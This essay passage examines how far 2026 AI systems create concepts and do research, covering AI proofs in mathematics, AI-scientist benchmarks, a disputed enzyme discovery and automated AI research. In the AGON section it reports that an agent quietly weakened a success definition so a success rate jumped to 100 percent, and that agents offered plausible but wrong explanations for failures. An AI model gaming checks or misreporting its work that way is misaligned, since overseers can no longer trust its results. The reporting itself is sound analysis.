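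A comparable test of learning on the job could check whether an agent's hundredth pull request to a project needs fewer corrections than its first, with the same underlying model throughout. METR gave each agent one attempt at each problem, so its comparison couldn't detect such an improvement.

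## Mathematical research

Patel changed his mind mainly because of progress in mathematics. People have often called mathematics AI-complete, usually because research takes more than deriving consequences from given definitions. Mathematicians also have to choose the definitions, notice when two subjects resemble each other, and occasionally invent a new concept.

In the 1750s, Leonhard Euler published a formula for solids with flat faces: corners minus edges plus faces equals 2. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But a square picture frame with mitered joints has 16 corners, 32 edges and 16 faces, which gives 0. Mathematicians could have excluded frames from the definition of a solid. Instead they eventually found that the total depends on the number of holes, even for shapes with no flat faces, and the total became a central concept of topology. They could not have calculated in advance which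 response would be more useful.

Mathematical research also relies on analogies. Whole numbers factor into primes, and polynomials factor into simpler polynomials by much the same rules. In the 1940s, André Weil used this resemblance to prove an easier counterpart of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Seeing which analogies are worth pursuing seems to require a conceptual model of a large part of the field.

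### Using concepts and creating them

The AI safety researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen accepts that machines can do a great deal with concepts people have already created. Writing as TsviBT in *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* (2023), he argued that this is poor evidence that they can create new ones. He later compared language models to search engines, which can display a Billy Collins poem after a few keystrokes, but only because Collins wrote it. He added that companies train models on short tasks with clear answers, and that people find success at these tasks especially impressive.

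Benson-Tilsen gave a 3 to 10 percent chance of AGI within about 10 to 15 years and a median date of around 2075. He said he had almost no idea how much more understanding it would take. This is a claim about how hard AGI is to build, and it is based on a narrower claim that AGI requires the ability to create concepts.

In the comments, other researchers asked what would surprise him. He eventually named three things:

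- a model that comes up, on its own, with many concepts that mathematicians find as interesting and relevant as their own;
- a model that does insightful science on its own;
- a model that performs like current ones after learning from 300 times less data.

A single new definition would not be enough. Benson-Tilsen pointed out that a short script could print thousands of definitions of the form "a space in which every subset with property P also has property Q", and that some would probably be new and useful. It would be different if a model had invented one of the standard notions of curvature. He also said he would be fairly impressed by a model that could reliably tell valid proofs from invalid ones.

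One proposed experiment was to train a model on text with every trace of angular momentum removed, then see whether it could learn to reason about the concept from a few examples. Angular momentum is the quantity that stays constant when a spinning skater pulls in her arms and speeds up. Nick Tarleton replied that a good reasoning model, given several suitable problems, would probably notice that the same quantity kept appearing. Benson-Tilsen conceded that this would not surprise him much. He had looked up the history and found that people worked on angular momentum in detail long before anyone developed the notation that now defines it. He concluded that most concepts develop over a similarly long history.

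That concession makes the argument harder to test. If human concepts grow gradually out of older ones, then a machine's new concept will also grow out of human ones, and a skeptic can always credit those instead. Another commenter, Ben Pace, suggested the fairer standard of whether a field adopts the concept. Pace thought the argument implied that language models would produce no new, widely adopted concept in any existing field within three years, and Benson-Tilsen roughly agreed. The three years ended in July 2026, shortly before the best-known AI proofs appeared.

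### How current systems find proofs

The first AI systems to do well at hard competition problems were specialized. DeepMind's AlphaGeometry (2024) combined a program that deduces everything it can from a diagram with a small language model that suggests what to add to the diagram. For example, to prove that a triangle with two equal sides has two equal angles, the deduction program needs the language model to suggest marking the midpoint of the third side. A line from there to the opposite corner splits the triangle into two smaller triangles with matching sides, so the two angles are equal.

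AlphaProof, also from 2024, worked in the formal language of the proof assistant Lean. It learned much as AlphaGo Zero did, with Lean in place of the rules of Go. Together with a newer AlphaGeometry, it scored 28 out of 42 at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, one point short of a gold medal. People had to translate the problems into Lean, and the systems took up to three days to solve some of them. A year later, general language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 within the contest's time limit, reading the problems and writing the proofs in ordinary English.

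The systems behind the 2026 results also start from general language models. As with programming, developers train them further on problems whose answers a computer can check. Many copies work in parallel on a hard problem. Anthropic describes one such effort from August 2026, which produced a new lower bound related to the Riemann hypothesis. Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, told an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis itself. The model tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself.

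Many attempts at a proof help only if someone can find the correct ones. If each attempt independently had one chance in a thousand of succeeding, 10,000 of them would almost certainly include a success, but a mathematician might have to read hundreds of wrong proofs to find it. (Real attempts are not independent, since copies of a model tend to get stuck in the same places.) Lean can check the proofs instead. For example, to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, a model can write the numbers as 2*m* and 2*n* and their sum as 2(*m* + *n*). Lean confirms that 2*m* + 2*n* equals 2(*m* + *n*). If the model wrote 2*mn* instead, Lean would reject the proof, however convincing the surrounding text.

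### 3SUM and shortest paths

One particularly well-documented result from 2026 concerns two textbook problems. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) covers both. In 3SUM, the task is to determine whether any three numbers in a list of *n* numbers add up to zero. For example, in the list −7, 1, 2, 5, 10, the numbers −7, 2 and 5 add up to zero. The method students learn takes about *n*² steps. In all-pairs shortest paths (APSP), the task is to find the shortest route between every two points in a network. The standard method takes about *n*³ steps for a network of *n* points.

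After failing for decades to improve the exponents 2 and 3, computer scientists hypothesized that they could not be improved. They then used reductions to show that many other problems were at least as hard. For instance, a much faster way to compare two family trees would also give a faster way to compute shortest paths, so there seemed little point in looking for one.

The new algorithm solves the last problem in a chain of these reductions. Suppose a city has *N* people and *D* clubs, where *D* is far smaller than *N*, and we want to count the clubs shared by each of *N*²/√*D* particular pairs of people. Checking every club for every pair takes *N*²/√*D* × *D* = *N*²√*D* steps. Fast matrix multiplication finds the answers for all *N*² pairs in slightly more than *N*² steps, but we don't need most of those answers. The new algorithm takes about *N*²/*D*<sup>0.063</sup> steps, which is fewer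 than it would take just to write down the answers for all *N*² pairs.

In 1969 Volker Strassen published a way to multiply two 2 by 2 tables of numbers using seven multiplications instead of the usual eight. Larger tables can be split into four blocks and treated the same way, so multiplying two 4 by 4 tables takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 64. The calculation forms a tree that branches at each level, with the individual multiplications as its leaves. In 1982 Don Coppersmith built a tree of this kind for long, thin tables, using an identity that Arnold Schönhage had found.

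The new algorithm prunes Coppersmith's tree by following a branch only if it leads to a wanted answer. With most known methods of matrix multiplication, pruning would not help enough, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried it with other identities and failed. Pruning works with Schönhage's identity because each answer needs only one leaf of its own and shares the rest with many other answers. The wanted answers therefore need few enough leaves in total to make pruning worthwhile. Each addition that prepares the leaves uses only one of the two tables, so the algorithm can do it once and reuse the result.

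Through the chain of reductions, this brings 3SUM down to *n*<sup>1.9992</sup> steps and shortest paths to *n*<sup>2.9995</sup>. The difference is negligible in practice. For a billion numbers, *n*<sup>1.9992</sup> is less than 2 percent smaller than *n*², and the formula leaves out an enormous constant factor. But the hypotheses were that no improvement of this kind was possible, so both are false.

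### What the model did and what people did

An Anthropic employee had asked an internal version of Claude to investigate open problems in the theory of cryptography. One task was to verify and improve some codes whose security depended on the assumption that a related problem about networks was hard to solve. Instead, Claude found an algorithm that undermined this assumption, first for typical cases and then for all cases. The session produced 16 million tokens of output without any human input. People had chosen the general area, but nobody had told the model to attack 3SUM.

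Anthropic gave the algorithm to Alman and Vassilevska Williams in September 2026. They simplified and strengthened it, replaced one of the model's reductions with published ones, and derived many further consequences. After they finished writing, another Claude model checked the main results in Lean.

Much of the result's importance comes from earlier human work. Researchers had spent about thirty years building reductions to show that problems were hard, and each reduction also turns a fast solution to one problem into a fast solution to another. One new algorithm therefore led to faster solutions for dozens of problems.

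Other people soon found better explanations. In *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)*, Chan, Itakura and colleagues (2026) do without the matrix tree. They write each number in binary and treat it as the set of positions that contain a 1. If two sets don't overlap, combining them gives the same result as adding the numbers. For example, 5 is 101 in binary and 2 is 010, and combining their sets gives 111, which is 7. If the sets overlap, the addition involves carrying and the results differ. The algorithm therefore scrambles the numbers at random enough times that the overlaps are likely to disappear in at least one round. It can then use a simple, well-known method for combining sets, pruned in a similar way.

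The whole solution takes about five pages, compared with about 18 for the original matrix step alone. Better understanding this solved problem also led directly to the solution of another. The same approach works for finding five, seven or any larger odd number of numbers that add up to zero, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams had listed as an open problem because their method didn't seem to extend to it. However, Chan and colleagues mention an AI-generated solution on a website that appeared to use the same concept. It had passed Lean's checks, but no person had written an explanation of it.

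### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 had a similar division of labor. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the logic problem of deciding whether *n* true-or-false variables can satisfy a list of conditions, each involving up to three of them. Trying every combination takes 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the hypothesis in 1999, which states that every method takes at least 2<sup>*cn*</sup> steps for some fixed *c* above zero. According to Geekweek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę*, Anthropic estimates that over 800 papers relied on the hypothesis.

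Models at OpenAI and Anthropic found faster algorithms on the same day, October 16. *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time* (Strassle, 2026) gives the new running time as 2 to the power of a constant times *n*/√(log *n*). The exponent eventually falls below *cn* for any positive *c*, but √(log *n*) grows so slowly that it is only 10 with 2<sup>100</sup> variables. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that algorithms of this type can't beat existing ones on general 3-SAT problems with fewer than about 2<sup>6000</sup> variables, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

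OpenAI's model produced a proof in Lean the next day, but three experts then spent ten days making the argument readable. Other researchers worked out what followed from it. Strassle extended the speedup from 3-SAT to every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) proposed falling back on a weaker hypothesis from 1990, which rules out running times such as 2 to the power of *n*<sup>0.99</sup>. The new algorithms don't contradict this hypothesis, and researchers can use it to prove that problems are hard, much as they used the stronger one.

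### Who chose the other problems

In September 2026, OpenAI proved that a smooth flow governed by the Navier–Stokes equations for fluids can develop a singularity in a finite time. This solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which the Clay Mathematics Institute selected in 2000. Quanta Magazine reports that 10,000 agents worked on the proof for 88 hours, but the approach was older. Scientific American explains that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had seen how to exploit a part of the equations that others mostly overlooked. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge spent about a year developing the idea with Anthropic's models, and in August they proved the same kind of breakdown for fluids without friction. The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* reports that Buckmaster accused OpenAI of copying their approach. OpenAI denied having had any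 access to their work.

The Riemann hypothesis, proved with AI in November, also came from the Clay list. Bernhard Riemann posed it in 1859. He had extended a sum over the whole numbers to the complex numbers, which was necessary to state the problem, and noticed a pattern in where the result is zero.

People also supplied the concepts behind VP ≠ VNP, another result that AI systems at Anthropic and OpenAI proved in November. In the late 1970s, Leslie Valiant defined VP, roughly the formulas that a short series of additions and multiplications can compute, and the apparently larger class VNP, and asked whether they differ.

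In 1954, Chen Ning Yang and Robert Mills published the Yang–Mills equations, which describe the carriers of the strong nuclear force. In October, OpenAI announced a proof that the quantum version of pure Yang–Mills theory makes mathematical sense in four dimensions, which is half of another Millennium problem. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports that a group led by the physicist David Gross was to review the proof. The group accepted it in November but said OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work behind it.

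### Whether the proofs contain new concepts

Mathematicians who have studied individual AI proofs mostly describe them as skillful uses of known tools. In 1946 Paul Erdős conjectured that, among *n* points in a plane, the largest possible number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows only slightly faster than *n*. An OpenAI model disproved this. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads the company's mathematical work, said the model "did not invent something fundamentally new", according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*. The tools were familiar, although nobody seems to have applied them to this problem before. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who examined the proof, thought people still had a vital role in digesting and improving it. Melanie Matchett Wood suggested that experts had made little progress because they believed the conjecture was true.

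Scientific American reports that another OpenAI proof combined methods people had already tried and got slightly more out of them. Andrew Sutherland expects that many more supposedly hard problems will turn out to have easy solutions. Experts and students may spend less time on a problem once it has a reputation for being hard, which helps preserve that reputation.

That explanation is plausible for obscure conjectures but much less plausible for the Riemann hypothesis, which generations of leading mathematicians tried to prove. It is too early to tell whether the November proofs contain concepts of lasting value. That will depend on whether other people use those concepts on other problems.

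The 3SUM algorithm is a borderline case, since one could say that the model recognized where an old idea would work or that it created a new one out of old parts. Chan and colleagues note that the algorithm was surprising because researchers normally use matrix multiplication as a black box and have seldom gained anything by changing its internals. Within weeks, several groups were studying how to multiply tables with selected entries as a problem in its own right, which is the kind of adoption Pace had in mind. But Andreas Björklund and colleagues had already used similar pruning for a different purpose in a 2010 paper.

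In a comment on Benson-Tilsen's post, Raemon argued that human creativity is mostly the combination of existing concepts too, and that very clever people are just faster at it and have better pieces to combine. If so, these proofs differ from human work only in degree. Benson-Tilsen disagreed, partly because he thinks even small children create many concepts as they make sense of the world.

So far, the results fit his narrower claim. AI systems have met his condition of telling valid proofs from invalid ones, but no model has steadily produced concepts that mathematicians value as highly as their own. The results count heavily against the more common belief that solving the most famous open problems would first require inventing deep new concepts. At least some of those problems were solved with existing ideas, applied with more persistence and a wider knowledge of the literature than any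 one person has.

### The Fields medalists' statement

On September 11, 2026, three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 Fields Medalists published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. Tao (2026), one of the signatories, invited others to sign, and more than 7,200 people did within five days.

The medalists accept that language models can now solve major open problems, but they object to AI companies using such problems as benchmarks, because solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for the goal of conceptual understanding. According to the text printed in Digi24's *Cei mai mari 25 de matematicieni ai lumii avertizează asupra amenințării AI*, the solution of a famous problem used to be a clear sign that somebody had found new insights and methods, which others then studied and simplified. If a machine can solve the problem without that process, a solution is no longer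 a clear sign of new insights and methods. Similarly, the Winograd schemas stopped being a reliable test of broad common sense when programs learned to answer them without it.

According to Yicai's *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026), the signatories also warn that new ideas from AI will not come alive unless mathematicians develop them and connect them to the rest of the field. The 3SUM result supports this, because people found the extension to odd numbers of terms while looking for a simpler explanation. Hindustan Times' *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI’s methods* reports that Hugo Duminil-Copin, another signatory, compared getting a proof from AI to being dropped on the summit of Mount Everest rather than climbing it.

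The medalists are also concerned about students, who develop their abilities by working on problems. *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (Gowers, 2026) opens with a good example. At about 11, Timothy Gowers tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, beginning with cubes. The differences between 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 are 7, 19, 37 and 61. The differences between those are 12, 18 and 24, and the next differences are all 6. Gowers failed to prove the theorem, but he discovered that repeatedly taking differences of consecutive *n*th powers always leads to a constant, 1 × 2 × … × *n*.

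Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) contains two criticisms. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replies that mathematicians already rely on theorems they don't fully understand. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, for instance, is thousands of pages long, more than any individual can master. In Nguyen's view, machine proofs give mathematicians more reliable results, and people can choose which of them are worth understanding. M. Levent Doğan agrees that understanding is the goal but points out that universities have long rewarded people for how many papers they publish. Doğan also questions the assumption that AI will become extremely good at proving theorems while lacking some deeper ability.

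Impagliazzo has a similar doubt. In the AFP interview *Shock, vindication, regret*, he said he would have preferred a human to refute his hypothesis, because a person could have explained the thinking behind the proof. He expects AI to take over most of the solving and leave people to verify and explain, but only until the following year's models arrive. AI already helps with some of that work. Two researchers used swarms of AI agents to find the first short version of the 3SUM matrix algorithm, which cut 18 pages to seven.

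## Experimental science and AI research

A mathematician can use a proof assistant to check within minutes whether a proof is correct. In an experimental science, getting a result may take months, and people may still disagree about what it means, so there are more points at which a system might need broad understanding.

Imagine that the bacteria in one of a laboratory's flasks grow unusually slowly. A research project on them has six steps.

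1. *Question*: someone decides that the slow growth is worth investigating.
2. *Hypothesis*: a virus may have infected the bacteria.
3. *Design*: filter out the bacteria and add the remaining liquid to a healthy flask. A virus would pass through the filter and slow the growth there too.
4. *Execution*: do this and measure the growth.
5. *Interpretation*: the healthy flask slows down, which fits the hypothesis.
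6. *Decision on what to do next*: repeat the experiment, identify the virus or drop the matter.

But a technician may have changed detergents the week before and left traces on the glass, which the biologist couldn't learn from a database of bacterial genes. Detergent also passes through a filter, so the result would look the same. A biologist who thought of this would put a hundredth of the liquid into a fresh flask of healthy bacteria, wait, and repeat. After three rounds only a millionth of the detergent would remain, whereas a virus would have multiplied in every flask.

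According to the bottleneck argument, a narrow system can run an experiment and choose among hypotheses and designs listed in advance, but is likely to fail at choosing the question, interpreting the results and deciding what to do next, because these depend on facts nobody thought to list and on a sense of what matters.

### A robot with a restricted problem

A narrow system called Adam went through most of these steps years before language models could help. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes Adam as a robot that studied the genes of baker's yeast. Adam stored biologists' knowledge of yeast and several competing hypotheses as logical statements. It chose experiments that would distinguish between the hypotheses, ran them with laboratory robotics and updated the probability of each hypothesis.

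For example, three genes might each be the one that codes for a certain enzyme, with a probability of one third. Deleting the right gene slows growth nine times in ten, and deleting a wrong one slows it one time in ten. If the robot deletes gene A and growth slows, the probability that A is the right gene rises to

(1/3 × 0.9) / (1/3 × 0.9 + 2/3 × 0.1) ≈ 0.82.

King argues that science suits machines well because its problems are restricted in scope. A system that studies yeast doesn't need "comprehensive knowledge of vegetables, politics and every other aspect of the world". This is a direct objection to the premise that almost any fact might turn out to matter. King's other reason is that nature doesn't try to deceive the system, as a business rival might.

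Automated experimentation works for the robot scientist Adam because its designers specified what a hypothesis could look like and what each result would mean. But factors other than genes, such as contaminated glassware, can affect an experiment, and a robot that considers only hypotheses about genes will treat their effects as evidence about genes. King accepts that people still have a better tacit understanding of experiments and are better at choosing questions that are important as well as tractable. He also distinguishes doing science from making predictions, because people give a program like AlphaFold its problem, its data and its measure of success.

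Newer systems use language models to cover more of the work. *A Survey of AI Scientists* (Tie, Zhou and Sun, 2025) examined more than 50 such systems and found that most did well at only two or three of six stages. Two of the stages involve producing a paper, and none is devoted to interpreting the results.

### ASI-Bench

How far a system gets without help depends on how much help it normally receives. *ASI-BENCH* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured this in August 2026 with 60 research projects from 11 fields, including astronomy, medicine and robotics. It tested 18 combinations of a language model and the agent software that runs it. Each project came with four sets of instructions, while the data, required results and scoring stayed the same.

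| Level | What the instructions contain | Average score (out of 100) | GPT-5.6 Sol (ultra) |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | Method, equations and step-by-step procedure | 50.91 | 71.78 |
| B2 | Method only | 29.10 | 49.57 |
| B3 | Goal and data only | 26.62 | 51.60 |
| B4 | Goal, data and irrelevant information | 26.99 | 50.41 |

In one project, the agent receives snapshots of an uneven pattern changing across a surface and has to predict what it will look like later. At level B1, the instructions give the exact equation, explain how to break the pattern into waves and supply formulas for moving it forward in time. At B2, they describe only the type of equation and which families of solvers suit it. At B3, the agent has to work all this out from the snapshots. At B4, it also gets misleading suggestions about other types of equation, along with irrelevant chatter about sports and deadlines.

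The irrelevant information made almost no difference. This counts slightly against Dreyfus's worry about relevance, although ignoring sports news is much easier than realizing that a change of detergent matters.

Removing the step-by-step procedure lowered the systems' scores by 21.82 points, and also removing the name of the method lowered them by only another 2.48. About nine-tenths of the loss therefore came from removing the procedure. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is turning a method into a working procedure.

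The pattern project shows why this is hard. In its equation, a ripple half as long as another dies away 16 times as fast, so a simple simulation has to take steps a sixteenth as long or its errors grow until the numbers are useless. Special solvers avoid this problem, but whoever writes one has to remove false waves that the calculation creates and keep rounding errors out of the solver's coefficients. The B1 instructions explain how to do both. An agent that knows only the solver's name can get either wrong and still produce a plausible picture.

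Token use supports the same conclusion. Agents used an average of 4.35 million tokens per project with full instructions and 6.91 million with only the method, more than at any other level. With only the method, they had to follow somebody else's choice and reconstruct the details themselves.

The small loss from B2 to B3 doesn't prove that choosing a method is easy, because an agent that can't make a method work gains little from being told which one to use. The step from B1 to B2 removes more than procedure. In the pattern project, it also removes the equation, which is much of the scientific answer. The agents worked without external tools, whereas a scientist who knew the name of a solver would normally look up somebody else's code. The results cover only AI systems, so they don't show how many points a scientist would lose under the same conditions.

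Even at B3, people had already chosen the question and knew the answer, so the benchmark tests forming a hypothesis, designing and running the experiment, and part of interpreting the results. The agents had great trouble with these middle stages of a project, which should be easier than the first and last stages if the bottleneck argument is right.

Claude has done well at one step of real biological projects, where a laboratory can test the result. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) describes using Claude to design binders, proteins that attach to a chosen target. Designing a binder is often an early step toward a drug. Claude succeeded for 14 of 15 targets, and 22 to 35 percent of its designs worked, compared with a typical 10 to 15 percent. eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* reports that,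 by Anthropic's figures, 40 percent of one model's designs for the regulatory protein RBX1 worked, compared with 3.7 percent for human entrants in an earlier competition.

Agents sometimes fail because they lack an ordinary tool. Anthropic also describes a test in which several agents had to retrieve viral sequences from a public database. Even the strongest models weren't accurate enough to build a reliable dataset, but accuracy rose to nearly 100 percent once the researchers gave them a conventional program to do the retrieval.

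### A study with 288 participants

ASI-Bench runs entirely on computers. *Closing the empirical loop* (Wehr, Rideaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that also collected data from people. More than 50 agents, using models from several companies, produced three psychology papers about visual memory, the ability to rotate shapes in the mind and the vividness of mental images. Each paper took an average of 17 hours of computing and cost about $114, on top of some $4,500 in payments to participants.

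The system formed the hypotheses, calculated how many participants it needed, prepared the recruitment, wrote thousands of lines of analysis code and drafted the papers. People supplied two established memory and rotation tasks and a questionnaire, already built into a website, and told the system to design its studies around them. They also obtained ethics approval, checked the settings, launched the experiment, monitored data collection and later chose which versions of the figures to use.

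These contributions made the question and the design much less open-ended. All three papers also used the data from the first study. The system calculated that its third study needed 566 participants, but it had 277 usable ones.

Its main results were negative. For example, people with precise visual memories weren't noticeably better at rotating shapes. This can mean that the two abilities are unrelated or that the tasks are bad at measuring differences between people. A task that produces the same strong effect in everybody is often poor at ranking individuals. The second paper discussed this problem at length but never tested whether its own measures were reliable, so expert reviewers found its conclusions too confident.

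The reviewers praised the statistics, the data screening and the coverage of earlier research. They also found misrepresented theories, claims the data didn't support, and a paper whose stated threshold for excluding data differed from the one actually used. Human authors make all these mistakes too. Wehr and colleagues, most of whom work for the company that built the system, concluded that it lacked the fine judgment that comes from years in a field.

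When they ran the third study five more times from the same research question, the analyses differed considerably but reached the same broad conclusions. This suggests that the conclusions weren't due to chance variation between runs. But all the runs could still share a misunderstanding, for example if every agent had overlooked the detergent.

The models were from 2025, and newer ones would probably write better papers. But the experiment was possible because psychologists can do some of their work through a website. Biologists still have to do tasks such as filtering the contents of a flask by hand.

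### The enzyme search

In September 2026, Anthropic announced a discovery that it said Claude had made much more independently. *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) states that Claude found the system with "only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR, which scientists turned into a gene-editing tool, is a defense system in bacteria that keeps pieces of viral DNA between short repeated sequences and uses them to recognize the same viruses later.

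Anthropic's scientists asked for interesting new examples of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. About 950 agents searched DNA databases for 21 hours. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, the agents found more than 200,000 genes for such enzymes and picked out 20 for a closer look, which would take an expert weeks or months. One agent noticed a row of short repeats beside the gene for an odd-looking enzyme in viruses that infect bacteria, and filed a report for people to review.

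Biologists already knew about the enzyme. *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* (The Indian Express) reports that Anthropic considered the new part to be the repeats and an additional protein. Human scientists did all the laboratory experiments. The experiments hinted that the system might be programmable, like CRISPR, but nobody yet knew what it did.

Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said he and his colleagues had been studying the same systems for four years. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that they had identified the repeats more than a year earlier, partly from the same 2022 experiment that Claude used as evidence. They hadn't published the finding, but Mestre had shared drafts and findings with Claude while using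 it for his work.

Anthropic replied that it hadn't trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists had no access to them. Mestre doesn't allege deliberate copying. In Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, he says it is more plausible that the search involved much more prior knowledge and human direction than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests. Mestre is also a co-inventor on a 2023 patent filing that covers the enzymes. Patent applications normally become public after 18 months, so a model could have learned about the enzymes from the filing, though not necessarily about the repeats.

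Anthropic's scientists gave the agents five known enzymes as examples but, according to The Irish Times, didn't describe their exact prompts. So outsiders can't tell whether the instructions were more like B3 or B1 in ASI-Bench. A prompt like "Look for interesting reverse transcriptases" would have left the agents to decide what was interesting, while an instruction to check for repeats beside each gene would have given them the most important idea. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas, noted that four of the report's six authors were senior experts in the field. Even a short prompt from such experts can contain a lot of judgment, because they know which family of enzymes is worth searching.

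If Anthropic's account is accurate, an agent recognized the importance of an unusual pattern that nobody had listed beforehand. Under the bottleneck argument, a narrow system couldn't do this. Claude is a general model, so the result would not refute the necessity claim, but it would count against the idea that AI systems can only carry out procedures. Mestre's earlier work doesn't change this, provided the information didn't reach the model, because people often make the same discovery independently.

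Noticing the pattern in this enzyme system was only part of the project, and the rest had hardly begun. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London told Scripps News that most of the work is in turning an "interesting pattern" into "useful knowledge".

### Where the bottleneck moves

Scientists' own reports suggest this is becoming common. Codreanu and colleagues from Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain for *AI in Science: Early Insights* (September 2026). On average, the scientists estimated that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, and nearly half used it every day. About 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25 percent said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as AI makes some stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones such as testing and checking.

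A backlog of untested hypotheses can grow even while research speeds up. A group that used to think of ten hypotheses a month and test eight might now think of twenty and test ten, so its backlog grows by ten a month instead of two. Choosing which hypotheses to test also becomes more important, because the group now has to leave out half of them.

The seven-hour estimate may be unreliable, since developers in METR's 2025 trial believed AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down. Google also has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells AI systems to scientists. The answers about backlogs are probably more reliable, because scientists can count untested hypotheses more easily than they can estimate how long their work would have taken without AI.

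### AI research

Research on AI avoids many of these delays because nobody has to grow bacteria or recruit volunteers. If someone thinks a change to the training method will make a model better at mathematics, an agent can write the code, train a small model with and without the change, and compare the scores overnight. The agent can work on the next idea while the first experiment runs.

A score helps only if it measures the right thing and somebody notices when it doesn't. *AGON* (Sun, Ren et al., 2026) describes a research system that ran thousands of rounds of planning, coding and checking over three months, in more than ten fields. People gave it short descriptions of topics and wrote none of the code. Its most serious failures were in interpreting results. In a robotics project, the trained robot never touched the target object in 1,280 attempts, but the software recorded every attempt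 as a normal completion and the agents didn't notice the problem. In another case, the success rate rose from zero to 100 percent because an agent had quietly weakened the definition of success.

The agents were also good at finding plausible but wrong explanations for problems. In one case, a search program performed badly because someone had reversed its reward, so it favored the worst moves. When asked about the poor results, the system attributed them to a feature of the search method and never checked the rewards. Agents whose only job was to criticize the work also missed many failures of this kind.

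Sun and colleagues link some failures to the way scientists write. A published paper describes the final version of an experiment and leaves out the settings that failed, the early signs of trouble and the tricks that made it work. A model that has read every paper may therefore know all the methods and still lack the knowledge to use them. This would explain why naming the method helped so little in ASI-Bench.

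Sun and colleagues' catalogue doesn't show how often each failure occurred, and it covers only one system, using the models available in early 2026. Some of the problems were also easy to fix. For example, the system would wait five hours for a job to finish before discovering that it had crashed after five seconds. A short addition to the instructions made it check earlier. They found no such fix for the failures to notice an anomaly, though they expect better models to reduce them.

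### Research taste

*Research taste* is skill at choosing which questions, experiments and results are worth pursuing. People call it the last bottleneck in AI research because agents can increasingly do the rest of the work. A laboratory might have enough chips to run 100 experiments a month. If agents write code ten times as fast, the laboratory can prepare 1,000 experiments but still run only 100. If better choices raise the share that succeed from 5 percent to 10 percent, the laboratory gets twice as many useful results from the same chips.

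Good taste often means accepting a high chance of failure. An idea with a 5 percent chance of improving a model by 30 percent has an expected gain of 1.5 percent, while an idea with a 60 percent chance of improving it by 1 percent has an expected gain of only 0.6 percent. Sun and colleagues found that their reviewing agents preferred safe ideas. Other agents accepted the reviewers' criticism without checking it, and projects drifted toward dull results. The team reduced the problem by making reviewers judge an idea's chance of success separately from its potential importance. But when a first experiment failed, the system still tended to give up or declare the project ready to write up.

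AI research may need less taste than other sciences, because a laboratory can replace some of it with small experiments. If testing an idea on a small model takes a thousandth of the compute of a full-size test, the laboratory can try 1,000 ideas with the compute for one full-size test. It can also train a model to predict the results of the laboratory's past experiments, which makes part of taste a skill that can be scored. Neither method fully replaces taste, because some changes that help small models do nothing for large ones, and past experiments provide little evidence about questions nobody has asked before.

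The claim that AI research requires human taste is stronger for choosing new directions than for the many small improvements that make up much of the work. A company could automate most of those improvements and still depend on a few people to decide what to try when small improvements stop helping.

### How much faster research becomes

OpenAI's estimates of how often agents complete its researchers' tasks without help, which rose sharply during 2026, are among the most direct measurements from inside an AI company. But these success rates don't measure how much faster the researchers work. Say a researcher spends 20 hours of a 40-hour week on tasks that agents could attempt, and the agents complete tasks worth 8 of those hours. The week's work then takes the researcher 32 hours, which is 1.25 times as fast. Time spent checking the agents' work reduces this gain, and the gain is larger if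 the agents also do useful work that nobody would otherwise have done.

A whole project speeds up less than the work within it, because people and agents both have to wait for training runs. If a ten-week project consists of five weeks of work and five weeks of waiting, working 1.25 times as fast shortens it to nine weeks. Even if the work took no time, the project would still take five weeks. Shortening it further requires smaller experiments, more chips or better choices about what to run.

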